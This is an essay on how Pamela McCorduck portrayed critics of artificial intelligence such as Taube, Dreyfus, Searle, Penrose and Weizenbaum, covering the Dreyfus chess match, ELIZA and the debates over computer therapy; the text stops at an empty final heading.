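# Pamela McCorduck on the critics of artificial intelligence: Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and others

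## What did McCorduck write, and how did she explain hostility to AI?

Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021) was a British-born American writer. Her *Machines Who Think* (1979) was the first widely read history of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. She based it on interviews with the scientists who had started the field in the 1950s, and also covered critics who thought them deluded or dangerous. The two most important critics were Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley who said that the research programme would fail, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who said that researchers should not pursue parts of it. Later histories of AI borrowed her chronology and much of her storyline, which is one reason her treatment of the critics matters.

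McCorduck was an English student at Berkeley in 1960 when she went to work for Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were assembling *Computers and Thought* (1963), an anthology of early AI papers. In 1965 Feigenbaum, by then at Stanford, hired her as his assistant. She married the computer scientist Joseph Traub in 1969 and moved with him to Pittsburgh, where he headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon. She published two novels and taught English at the University of Pittsburgh. In the mid-1970s she interviewed the four men who became the main figures of her history: Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon, Marvin Minsky at MIT and John McCarthy at Stanford. Publishers did not see the point of the book, and in her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) counted more than thirty rejections before W. H. Freeman took it.

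These founders built symbolic AI, programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules that people wrote. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed an "advice taker" that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in formal languages. Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw had already written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in mathematical logic. Their General Problem Solver compared the present state of a problem with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If it could not apply that operation at once, it made applying it a new, smaller goal. Newell and Simon thought that people solve problems in much the same way. This is the information-processing model, the view that human thinking is the step-by-step manipulation of symbols and that a computer can reproduce it. When McCorduck argued about the model with Simon in October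 1977, she concluded that it had at first seemed relevant only to psychologists, and that most AI researchers felt no need to copy natural intelligence. A program can still be useful even if an objection to the model as a theory of mind succeeds.

### Where the critics stand in the book

McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* has fourteen chapters in five parts, and the contents pages of the Freeman edition print a short summary under each title. Part I runs from ancient automata to the first computers. Part II covers the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field's founders first gathered, then the information-processing model and the programs that played chess and checkers. Part III, "Resistance", has two chapters. Chapter 8, "Us and Them", covers the critics in general, and chapter 9, "L'Affaire Dreyfus", covers Dreyfus, whom the summary calls the bitterest of them. Part IV, "Realizations",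 has three chapters on robots, language and practical applications. Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) and the responses to it are reviewed in Part V, in chapter 13, "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", which also discusses whether anyone can really create artificial intelligence and, if so, whether they should.

By the page numbers, the three chapters take up about 65 of some 355 pages, and Dreyfus alone gets more than twice the space of chapter 8. That is a lot of room for opponents in a history told largely through interviews with the founders. But the order of the chapters also affects how readers see the critics. Those who said AI could not work appear just after the first successes and just before a set of new ones. The moral question comes last, after the technical doubts have been dealt with, which keeps the claim that AI will fail well apart from the claim that it is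 morally wrong.

The twenty-fifth anniversary edition of *Machines Who Think* (McCorduck, 2004) adds a new foreword, two timelines and a 30,000-word afterword to the original parts. Her 2019 memoir, written when she was nearly eighty, is by far the sharpest of the three about individual critics.

### The Wicked Queen

According to its summary, chapter 8 offers "some speculations" about why AI "seems to provoke people to extremes". McCorduck recalled in the memoir that she had called her main speculation the Wicked Queen syndrome in the 1979 book, after the queen in *Snow White* who asks her mirror who is the fairest. The critic of AI wants to know who is the smartest, and wants the answer to be "you". McCorduck's explanation is that people think intelligence sets them above everything else in nature, so a machine with some share of it threatens their rank, and a book that shows the machine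 to be a fraud restores it. In the memoir she describes such attacks as soothing to humans "in their deep need to be number one".

McCorduck had two kinds of evidence for this. First, people argued so passionately and furiously about whether machines really think that she suspected they were defending human superiority, whatever they said they were defending. Second, the hostility depends on whether a machine has abilities that people are proud of. On her web page for the 2004 edition, she observed that nobody now feels threatened by a machine that adds and remembers better than a person does, while machines that handle symbols better "give us pause".

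The same page has an older and broader version of the idea, in which McCorduck contrasted two attitudes to thinking machines. The "Hellenic" attitude, which she traced to Homer's tales of robots forged by the god Hephaestus, welcomes them. The "Hebraic" attitude, which she traced to the commandment against graven images, holds that they are wicked or blasphemous. She thought both were still very much alive. She also gave a feminist version in the memoir's chapter "The Male Gaze", where she wrote that a machine's intelligence made nonsense of the "universally sanctified superiority of male thought", and that her own enchantment with AI may have been a way of sticking out her tongue at the people who had told her women must not be too smart. The Computer History Museum's *Panic and Privilege*, a first-person essay that is apparently also hers, applies a feminist analysis of how men look at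 women to AI, with AI in the women's place, and argues that an autonomous AI is frightening because it threatens male control.

These are different motives. Someone who thinks the machine blasphemous is defending God's position, while someone who fears for male control is defending a privilege that women never had. An angry critic might have any of these motives, or might think public money is being wasted, and an observer cannot tell which from the anger alone. McCorduck reported in the memoir that the critics deny such motives and say they worry instead about how machines that do not think as people do can share human values. She replied that this could be so, but that many humans would not recognise "our" values either. Her reply deals too quickly with an objection that has nothing to do with who is smartest.

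Even if McCorduck was right about the motive, a critic's motive cannot show that his argument fails. It can give a reason to check his testimony carefully, and it may explain why he keeps repeating a claim after the evidence has turned against it, or why the public buys his book. But if he says that a program works only on toy problems, the way to find out is to try it on harder ones, whatever his motive. Chapter 8 set out to explain hostility, which is a proper job for a historian, and that explanation becomes a problem only when it is used as a rebuttal.

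Her other general claim makes that substitution harder to defend. According to the chapter summary, the critics "give the lie to the idea that science is a disinterested enterprise". This applies to everyone in the story. In the summary of the Dreyfus chapter, he finds what his commitment leads him to expect, and scientists with the opposite commitment do the same. McCorduck included herself, writing in her journal in March 1975, "I'm no longer a disinterested party." But if interest disqualifies critics whose pride depends on AI's failure, it also disqualifies researchers whose careers depend on its success, and nobody is left to judge. It is more sensible to accept that they all have interests and examine what they said.

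### The first extremist

The summary of chapter 8 singles out Mortimer Taube as "the first extremist", but he fits the Wicked Queen badly. Taube (1910–1965) had a doctorate in philosophy from Berkeley and worked as a librarian. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) credits him with coordinate indexing, a forerunner of modern information retrieval. He had built a successful business processing data by computer, so he was hardly a humanist frightened by machinery. His short book *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* came out in 1961, well before Dreyfus or Weizenbaum had published a book on the subject. It has chapters on mechanical translation, learning machines, linguistic analysis and defence systems, and closes with an addendum called "On Scientific Aberrations".

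Taube's case starts with how AI researchers justified their projects. They argued that because no law of nature forbids a machine that learns or translates, it makes sense to try to build one. Taube thought science should not work this way. Once scientists accept explanations merely because nothing forbids their being true, he wrote in a passage that Bardi quotes, science "becomes indistinguishable from superstition". One of his main examples was the General Problem Solver. It followed abstract rules that worked in controlled settings, but Taube thought these had little to do with how people solve problems, which depends on context. In his view, researchers who called it a simulation of human problem-solving were claiming a result that nobody had obtained.

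The most original part of the book is Taube's explanation of why other scientists had not caught the mistake. In most sciences, experiments sooner or later expose a bad theory. Taube argued that this check was weak in AI because the field dealt with human artefacts and questions of logic. Colleagues, editors and government officials might have supplied another check, but they shared the field's assumptions, so they could criticise details but not the whole enterprise. Since the computers were expensive and the public was paying for them, he thought somebody from outside had to ask whether the enterprise was sound, much as critics judge art or literature without being painters or novelists. He wrote in his preface that critics of science may expect to be "pilloried and what is worse, disregarded".

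Taube's complaint about evidence and public money does not depend on human beings being special. He also rejected the doctrine that the brain is nothing but a machine, and a reader could look there for signs of the Wicked Queen. But the complaint would be just as strong, or as weak, if he had believed that the brain was entirely a machine.

Colin Garvey, a scholar of science and technology who studies AI's opponents, rates Taube far higher than McCorduck did. His *New Article on History of AI Criticism* (2021) calls *Computers and Common Sense* a mostly forgotten magnum opus, argues that much of it remains relevant despite the technical changes since, and describes Taube as an "information processing" insider who criticised AI on behalf of the public good. "Insider" is a little generous, because Taube knew the computing business from within but did not write programs of the kind he attacked,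 and his own theory of criticism called for an outsider. He also overreached. In the passages that Bardi reproduces, his test of aberration takes in alchemy, phrenology, psychoanalysis, opinion polls and the science of hotel keeping, which makes it too broad to be of much use. Machine translation, to which he gave a whole chapter, is now an everyday convenience. But he was right that a field that depends on public money and on promises needs judges who do not share its hopes. "Extremist" may be a fair description of his temper, but it has no bearing on his argument for oversight.

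### Later dissenters

In "Dissenters", a chapter of her memoir, McCorduck looked back on forty more years of opposition to AI and grouped the critics by their reasons. Scientists from distant fields had felt moved ("threatened?", she added) to show why AI could not be done. Most philosophers knew "in their hearts" that it was impossible and made up parables to prove it. Vartan Gregorian, the head of the New York Public Library, had simply misunderstood her. He gave a party for Dreyfus in the mid-1980s because he liked the idea that machines would never be interchangeable with humans, but McCorduck had never said they would be. Weizenbaum, unlike the others, believed that AI could succeed, but he thought that no good it did would make up for the evil.

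This classification groups critics by their state of mind. One based on their arguments would put the philosopher John Searle with the physicist Roger Penrose, since both deny that computation by itself can amount to understanding, and would put Taube in a different group.

Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate in physics at Bell Labs, telephoned McCorduck one morning before she was up and spent thirty minutes telling her why machines would never think. She called his arguments "pseudotechnical or not technical at all" and passed on a guess that religion lay behind the call: as a child Penzias had narrowly escaped the Holocaust, felt that God had saved him for something, and was a deeply observant Jew. The story is funny and rather affectionate, but it does not answer Penzias, because McCorduck repeated none of his arguments.

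Searle offers a famous argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes. Searle imagines himself alone in a room while people outside slip notes in Chinese under the door. He can't read Chinese, but he follows a program, as a computer would, that tells him which symbols to send back for the ones that come in. His answers are good enough that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Since he has run the program and still doesn't understand Chinese, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however convincing the output.

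McCorduck heard him present this at Columbia in 1981 and told him she was sorry that such a substantial challenge had not existed when she wrote her book. But her memoir describes a different argument, in which the man in the room translates Chinese into English by matching each character to a word. Her main reply is that translation instead requires knowledge of the world, which machines can now acquire from the vast amount of text on the internet. She pointed to Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and to a 2012 lecture in China at which Microsoft software turned Rick Rashid's spoken English into Mandarin in a simulation of his own voice. She called it "a real Chinese Room".

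This is a sound reply to anyone who says that machines will never translate well, but Searle did not say that. His thought experiment assumes that the people outside the room are already fooled, so every improvement in the machine only brings it closer to what he had asked his audience to imagine. Adding knowledge does not help either, since the man could follow a rulebook full of facts about China without understanding any of them. McCorduck also attributed to Searle the view that only humans can really understand, but his claim was narrower. He thought that brains are biological machines that do understand, and denied only that a program could produce understanding just by running.

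She came closer to Searle's argument in passing. She asked what this understanding is that people have and the machine lacks, and answered that it must be the "wonder tissue" in our heads, a joke she borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The serious point is that anyone who says two systems behave alike but only one understands should explain what the other is missing. In a footnote she cited an observation by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson about the time Simon had his children act out the steps of the Logic Theorist. It was doubtful that the children understood, yet they had proved the theorem. The example is very close to Searle's room, and it suggests that the understanding of whoever carries out the steps may be the wrong thing to look at.

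The best-known answer to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, though the man, who is one part of it, does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, and so contain the whole system, and still not know a word of Chinese. Earlier in the memoir, McCorduck had argued at length that intelligence belongs to systems and never to a single head, but she did not apply this idea to Searle's argument.

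McCorduck was harshest about Penrose. She heard him in July 1999 on a panel about computation, complexity theory and AI, at a mathematics meeting in Oxford, and wondered why nobody on it was an expert in AI. In her journal she called his performance "AI-envy disguised as sermon" and repeated another panellist's suspicion that his motives were religious. She also accused him of ignorance. The abstract of *Has Penrose Disproved A.I.?* likewise describes him as apparently unfamiliar with the literature of AI and of the philosophy of mind, and says that the few reviewers who agreed with his first book on the subject had always thought AI was bogus.

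The journal entry contains two substantive objections to Penrose. McCorduck complained that he kept appealing to experiments nobody could yet perform, which is a fair criticism of a theory that relies on unknown physics in the brain. She also objected that he made consciousness essential to intelligence. She took him to mean self-consciousness, which she considered a cultural invention of Renaissance Europe, and so concluded that much of humanity would fail his test. This second objection depends on a reading of "consciousness" that Penrose would hardly have accepted.

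Neither one addresses the argument that Penrose's books start from. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and therefore cannot be running that system or any other. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and people don't know this about whatever procedure describes their own reasoning. McCorduck's account of the Oxford panel leaves out both the argument and the reply.

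## How did she portray Hubert Dreyfus?

McCorduck explained Dreyfus's argument, something she later did not do for Penrose. Chapter 9 of *Machines Who Think*, "L'Affaire Dreyfus", starts with his case against AI and then turns to the quarrel over it. Much of that quarrel was about what he had and had not said, so it helps to begin with his own texts.

### What Dreyfus argued

Dreyfus (1929–2017) was teaching philosophy at MIT when he first wrote about AI, and he later moved to Berkeley. He worked in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as it is lived. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) started from four forecasts that Simon had made in 1957. Simon said that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the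 form of programs. The forecasts still had two years to run, but Dreyfus thought he could already see how they would turn out. He found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded dramatically on easy cases and then stalled. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and had mostly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are.

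He also enjoyed showing how people exaggerated modest results. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. Dreyfus found that the theorem was the elementary one that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and that historians credited the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described their chess program as "good in the opening", but in October 1960 it lost its last official game, in 35 moves, to a ten-year-old novice.

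Dreyfus explained the stall by a difference between how people and computers handle information. His example was a chess player's report of his own thinking, in which the player notices that a rook is undefended and then works out how to exploit it. Dreyfus agreed that computers can do the working out, which he called "counting out", but not the noticing, which he called "zeroing in". By Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, a human player considers far fewer than a hundred positions in analysing a move, and Dreyfus thought this was too few for the player to have found the rook by checking piece after piece. He proposed that cues from the whole board stay at the edge of the player's attention and make one area look promising. He argued that people also grasp what is essential in a problem and tolerate ambiguity, making a word or a threat only as definite as the occasion requires.

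His example from outside chess was betting on horses. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but occasionally the result depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

Dreyfus's comparison of AI with alchemy was rude but fairly exact. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus pointed out that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they gave up alchemy and worked on the nucleus instead. So he allowed that somebody might build an intelligent machine, but thought it would have to be something other than a digital computer. In a footnote he rewrote a hopeful passage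 by Feigenbaum and Feldman as a fifteenth-century plea to keep looking for the philosopher's stone. The passage came from *Computers and Thought*, the anthology McCorduck had worked on as a student.

### The four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed the field's confidence on a single "associationist assumption", that thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) replaced it with four assumptions and gave each its own chapter. He held that AI researchers needed at least one of the four and treated them as axioms when they were only hypotheses.

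- The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like a computer's on/off switches. Dreyfus cited neurophysiology to show that nerve cells also combine signals in graded, analogue ways.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information. Dreyfus replied that people use explicit symbols only against a background of unstated habits and expectations, without which the symbols would mean nothing.
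- The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can be put into formal terms, so that a machine could use it even if people do not think by rules. Dreyfus replied that much of what people know is skill that nobody can state, and that the success of equations in physics does not show that human behaviour will yield to them too.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can represent. Dreyfus replied that people do not first meet isolated facts and then give them meaning, but experience things as already connected and meaningful.

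These assumptions were not equally important to AI. Daniel Crevier, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, observed that by the early 1970s few people still held the biological assumption and nobody argued with Dreyfus about it. Newell and Simon's information-processing model, however, depended on the psychological assumption. Dreyfus's evidence against it included their own comparison of the General Problem Solver with a person solving the same logic problem, in which they had noted five discrepancies. He said this was as if Galileo had announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. That standard is too strict for psychology, since hardly any theory would meet it, but he was right that the discrepancies deserved more attention than they got. McCarthy could give up the psychological assumption without losing anything, because he only wanted a machine that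 had the knowledge. Dreyfus needed his last two objections to argue against McCarthy, and those are the ones that bear on whether symbolic AI could work.

Dreyfus conceded, as both critics and admirers tend to forget, that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer could in principle simulate it. But he denied that this showed the brain was computing, since a chemical solution settles into equilibrium without solving the equations that describe it. He also thought the calculation would take far too long to be practical.

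### The RAND paper

In McCorduck's chapter, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, hired Dreyfus for a summer, believing he was an impartial critic. Armer did not know that Dreyfus had already published a half-page objection to a talk Simon gave in the spring of 1961. Accounts date the job to 1965, but the first page of the resulting paper traces its origin to an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. The paper took Armer aback, and he held it up for a time before deciding that disliking a conclusion was no reason to suppress it. RAND released it in December 1965, and it became one of the institute's best sellers.

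Dreyfus's RAND paper "caused an uproar", McCorduck wrote. Simon accused Dreyfus of playing politics and resented seeing "the RAND name attached to that garbage". RAND had printed a note on the first page saying that the views were the author's own. But Newell, Shaw and Simon had issued much of their work as RAND papers, so the attack appeared in what was practically their own series, which may explain some of the anger.

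Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, dismissed a third of the paper as gossip and said that Dreyfus had deliberately taken every quotation out of context. In a full reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) argued that errors ran throughout the work and called Dreyfus's treatment of checkers and chess a muddle. This complaint has some merit, because Dreyfus had put checkers among the games whose possibilities a machine can count out and chess among those where it cannot, while admitting that the difference "need not be absolute". Papert's tone shows in headings such as "The Metaphysics of Ping-Pong" and "Being-Human vs. Being-a-Computer".

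Dreyfus remembered that his colleagues in AI did not dare be seen having lunch with him, and that Weizenbaum, who disagreed with him, made a point of being seen eating with him.

### The chess match

In June 1966 *The New Yorker* ran a short item on Dreyfus's paper and on the ten-year-old who had beaten a computer at chess. Papert, hoping to restore the field's reputation, then arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, reported the result under a headline saying that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus complained in print that he had never said a computer would not play chess. Simon replied that people bitten by Dreyfus's sharp-toothed prose were likely to bite back, and suggested that Dreyfus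 be the first to cool off, "a recovery of your sense of humor being a good first step".

Dreyfus's protest was only narrowly correct. In 1965 he had written that no existing chess program could play even amateur chess. He had also called his objection "only a practical" one for finite games, because a machine could in principle calculate every line of play. But he also wrote in the same paper that there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot, and that a program that relies on rules of thumb will eventually meet limits of principle. A careful reader could reasonably have concluded that Dreyfus had ruled out good computer chess.

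In her chapter summary, McCorduck wrote that Dreyfus examined the evidence for AI and found it wanting, then added, "However, a computer walloped him at chess". The "However" makes the defeat sound like a reply to his argument. The game did answer his remark about the state of computer chess, since it showed that one program could now beat one amateur. But his argument was about how people find the promising move, and whether a programmer could capture this in rules. One game could not settle that, and it had even less to do with translation or betting on horses.

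Later chess programs are better evidence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, it relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions. Counting out could therefore go much further than Dreyfus had thought feasible, though his description of human players could still be right. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In her memoir McCorduck quoted the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who wrote that it played "intuitively and beautifully". AlphaZero seems to have something like zeroing in, and it runs on digital hardware, so it is much stronger evidence against Dreyfus than the match with Mac Hack.

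### What she granted him and what she held against him

McCorduck also questioned the side that had won the chess match. If Dreyfus was so wrong-headed, she asked in the chapter, why had the people in AI not made more effort to contradict him? It was a fair question, even allowing for Papert's memo. An insider, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had written an early program for looking up Russian words in English, had already raised the matter in his preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book. He urged the field to use what was correct in Dreyfus and to put him right in public, "gently but ever so firmly", where he was mistaken. Oettinger thought the field had mostly shouted so far. Relations were not quite as bad as that suggests, since Dreyfus thanked Papert by name among the readers without whose help the book would have been easier to read "but also easier to dismiss".

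McCorduck faulted Dreyfus for his manner. She thought his derision had driven away the people he might have taught, and she considered this a pity. Even people outside the AI community can see what she meant. *AI prediction case study 2*, a later analysis by Kaj Sotala, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and a colleague, calls Dreyfus's 1965 paper "famously combative". Still, a researcher who ignores a sound objection because it came with an insult is partly to blame for not learning from it.

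In the chapter summary, McCorduck spread the blame more evenly, describing committed minds on both sides and calling the affair "a case study in the subjective side of science and philosophy". This is fairer to Dreyfus than treating him as a crank, but it makes the dispute sound like a clash of temperaments when parts of it had plain answers. By the end of 1967 no computer was chess champion and most psychological theories were not programs, so Dreyfus had been right on those points, whatever his commitments. McCorduck also wrote in the summary that the field kept meeting his demands, but she had evidently not made up her mind, because she added in brackets, "Or do they?"

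### Their dealings, by her account

The rest of the story comes only from McCorduck's memoir, published two years after Dreyfus died. She met him on 26 May 1976 at a panel in Berkeley organised by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic. To prepare, she had gathered notes on nineteenth-century physicians and philosophers who were certain that women could never think. In her opening remarks, she drew "a little parallel" between them and a philosopher who might now say the same of machines. The audience laughed and Dreyfus was furious. He protested that he had never said women couldn't think, and kept beginning sentences with "That's not what I said". In her journal she called him vicious, and she attributed his denials to the tricks of a professional rhetorician.

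The parallel is a good warning against people who declare in advance, and to their own advantage, that somebody else has no mind. But anyone could have found out that the women were thinking by talking to them, whereas the dispute was about whether any program of 1976 thought. The parallel also attributed to Dreyfus a position he did not hold. In a passage that Oettinger quotes in the preface, Dreyfus said there was no reason in principle why one could not build an artificial agent with a body, given components sufficiently like human ones. His quarrel was with digital computers, so he may well have been right when he said "That's not what I said".

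Afterwards they had a cordial dinner with the other panellists, and he agreed to an interview on 21 July. She found him nervous and likable. When she asked why he was so angry with AI researchers, he was surprised, and guessed that he was attacking in them the excessive rationality he disliked in himself. "Can't say I noticed any excess myself," she wrote. When she questioned his objections to AI, he astonished her by replying "Yes, that's weak" or "No, I don't have an answer for that." McCorduck did not record which objections these were, so it is unclear whether he conceded a central point or a detail. The exchange is also hard to reconcile with her later remark that Dreyfus "could never, ever utter the words, 'I was wrong.'"

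When McCorduck was preparing the 2004 edition of her book, she emailed Dreyfus for permission to reprint the quotations from his book that she had used in 1979. He insisted that she telephone, then refused permission and told her he was seriously considering suing her for defaming his character. She pointed out that her book was twenty-five years old, began to laugh, and said she would wait to hear from his lawyer. The memoir mentions no lawsuit. The new edition went to press without the quotations.

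They clashed again when she was promoting that edition on a San Francisco radio show and Dreyfus was the first caller. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had just held a 142-mile race for driverless cars, in which the best car went 7.4 miles. By her account, he gleefully offered this as proof of what machines could never do. She replied that science often advances in small steps, and that the best car might manage ten miles the next year and fifteen later. In 2005 several cars finished the course, led by Sebastian Thrun's. Dreyfus, who had spent forty years scolding AI researchers for extrapolating from early successes, had himself extrapolated from an early failure. McCorduck was right to expect progress, though her guess was also much too low.

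### From 1979 to 2019

By the time of her memoir, McCorduck judged Dreyfus's contributions to the debate "finally inconsequential". She described him bouncing on his chair "like the marionette of a demented puppeteer" and put his book among those that flatter human beings, as a case of the Wicked Queen. The chapter in *Machines Who Think* is much milder, although the reviewer Philip Mirowski noticed her disdain for philosophers. But her journal shows that she already thought badly of his conduct in 1976, while she was still writing that chapter. The difference is therefore partly due to the form of the two books. She gave him a hearing in the history and said what she had thought of him in the memoir, when she had forty years of progress in AI to support her view.

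McCorduck's verdict, "inconsequential", is hard to accept. Crevier wrote that "time has proven the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments", and McCorduck herself cited a better assessment in a footnote to her own passage. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook is the standard one in AI, had remarked that a more accurate title for Dreyfus's book would have been *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*. They were teasing him for claiming too much, but the narrower claim is still a large one, because AI's founders were relying on systems of roughly that kind. "Inconsequential" is easier to defend if she meant that he had little influence. Researchers in robotics and neural networks came to share some of his views in the 1980s, but they seem to have reached them largely on their own. By then he was at least part of the debate. Daedalus'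 *Artificial Intelligence*, a special issue of the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, printed essays by Papert, by McCorduck, and by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart.

Learned neural networks have since shown that Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules but wrong about the kind of machine needed. In 2026 they translate, converse, recognise faces and prove new theorems without anyone having written down the rules, as Dreyfus would have expected of any machine that could do these things. In 1965 he had even quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which fairly describes a neural network. But he took Shannon to mean that digital computers would not be enough, and these networks run on digital computers. Most of them also have no body, which he had come to think essential.

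## How did she answer Joseph Weizenbaum's moral objections?

Unlike Dreyfus, who said that AI would fail, Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) thought that a good deal of it might succeed and that people should leave some of it alone anyway. He fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936, helped to assemble a computer as a student in Detroit, wrote early banking software for General Electric and joined MIT in the 1960s. According to *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, a reappraisal of his work in The New Republic, the public's reaction to one of his own programs made him a sceptic.

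### ELIZA and Doctor

He published the program, ELIZA, in 1966 and named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to pass for a lady. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks into questions. If a user typed that she was unhappy, the program followed rules to rearrange her sentence into a question about why she was unhappy. It had no information about unhappiness or anything else. In *Machines Who Think* McCorduck called it "a short, tricky program, based on sleight of hand", and Weizenbaum would have agreed.

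*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists three reactions that shocked him. People wanted to talk to the program in private, and his secretary, who had seen him build it, asked him to leave the room. Some people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Some therapists proposed automating therapy. Weizenbaum wrote that he "had not imagined" that even one practising psychiatrist could want this. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted it for mental hospitals where even a lucky patient saw a psychiatrist only once a month.

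McCorduck opened her memoir with a similar scene. In 1965 she showed Andrei Yershov, a famous Soviet computer scientist, around Stanford. He wanted to try Doctor, a conversation program that she credited to Colby, though the name usually refers to ELIZA's therapist script. Yershov typed that he was tired from travelling. When the program told him to talk about his family, he began to confide his worries about his wife and children, while McCorduck and some graduate students stood behind him trying not to stare. He knew he was typing to a computer. McCorduck described this as "a connection between two minds", and wrote that she never thought it was wicked. The scene drew her towards AI and stayed with her for the rest of her life.

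Weizenbaum's description fits what happened at the teletype better than McCorduck's does. A tired man far from home will sometimes tell a stranger things he would not tell a friend. We learn something about the man from this, but it is no evidence of a second mind. But McCorduck also wondered what a less sophisticated person would make of such a conversation if a computer scientist could succumb to it, which was exactly Weizenbaum's worry.

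### What he thought computers should not do

Weizenbaum set out his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). RAND's review, *A Computer and Its Man*, says the book aims to show that there are activities computers ought not to engage in and kinds of research that nobody ought to do. Weizenbaum saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer might in principle reach, so his case did not rest on a limit to what machines could achieve. But he thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because people acquire much of what they know by growing up among other people, which a computer cannot do.

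Weizenbaum had two arguments for keeping certain jobs from computers, and they are easy to confuse. One is about competence. Since nobody knows how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". As the word "now" implies, this objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise machine.

His other argument would hold even then. He made it most clearly in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), his answer to a hostile review by McCarthy, who could not see what was wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that a lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that one has to ask what the patient loses. He compared the therapist with a surgeon, who must treat the patient as an object while cutting but should remember that the patient is a whole person. He feared that a patient who has to confide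 in a machine would come to see himself as an object too, and that this change in what people think they are would harm the whole culture. This is partly a prediction about patients, and he offered no evidence for it beyond his own conviction.

Both arguments rested on Weizenbaum's attack on what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason". Instrumental reason is reasoning only about the means to a given end, and he objected when people treated it as the whole of reason. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, another lecture slide, gives his example from the Vietnam War. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing, but they did not think it enough to say that the bombing was wrong, so they looked for an alternative that would do the same job. They recommended the widespread use of landmines.

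### The first replies

McCorduck reviewed Weizenbaum's book and the responses to it in chapter 13 of *Machines Who Think*, which at least gave his question separate treatment. His colleagues had been arguing about it for three years by then.

In 1976, the newsletter of SIGART, the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery, carried an exchange about Weizenbaum's book. Benjamin Kuipers, a young AI researcher at MIT, thought the book raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against the field. McCarthy was much angrier. Judging from Weizenbaum's reply, McCarthy repeatedly traced his views to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over jobs and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum called this warning "bizarre and absurd".

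McCarthy had also read Weizenbaum as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, which he had not said. Weizenbaum agreed with McCarthy that computers should not do a task that should not be done at all, and both thought psychotherapy was sometimes worth doing. They disagreed about whether a cure was the only thing that counted. McCarthy challenged him to "Show me a way to knowledge besides science!" Weizenbaum asked in return whether any authentic model of man could do without moral thinking, and concluded, "No wonder we talk past one another."

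Other scientists were more patient. Bruce Buchanan (1976), of Stanford's computer science department, wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that even readers who learned nothing new about computers could use the book's challenge "to sharpen our moral criteria". The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) fully accepted one of Weizenbaum's arguments. He wrote that compassion and judgment depend on having lived as a human being and shared love, so many realms would remain uniquely human. But he complained that it was hard to discuss policy with somebody who rejected instrumental reason in human affairs. The complaint was fair, because Weizenbaum could say why a moral objection should sometimes be enough but gave his readers little help in deciding when.

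### McCorduck's objections

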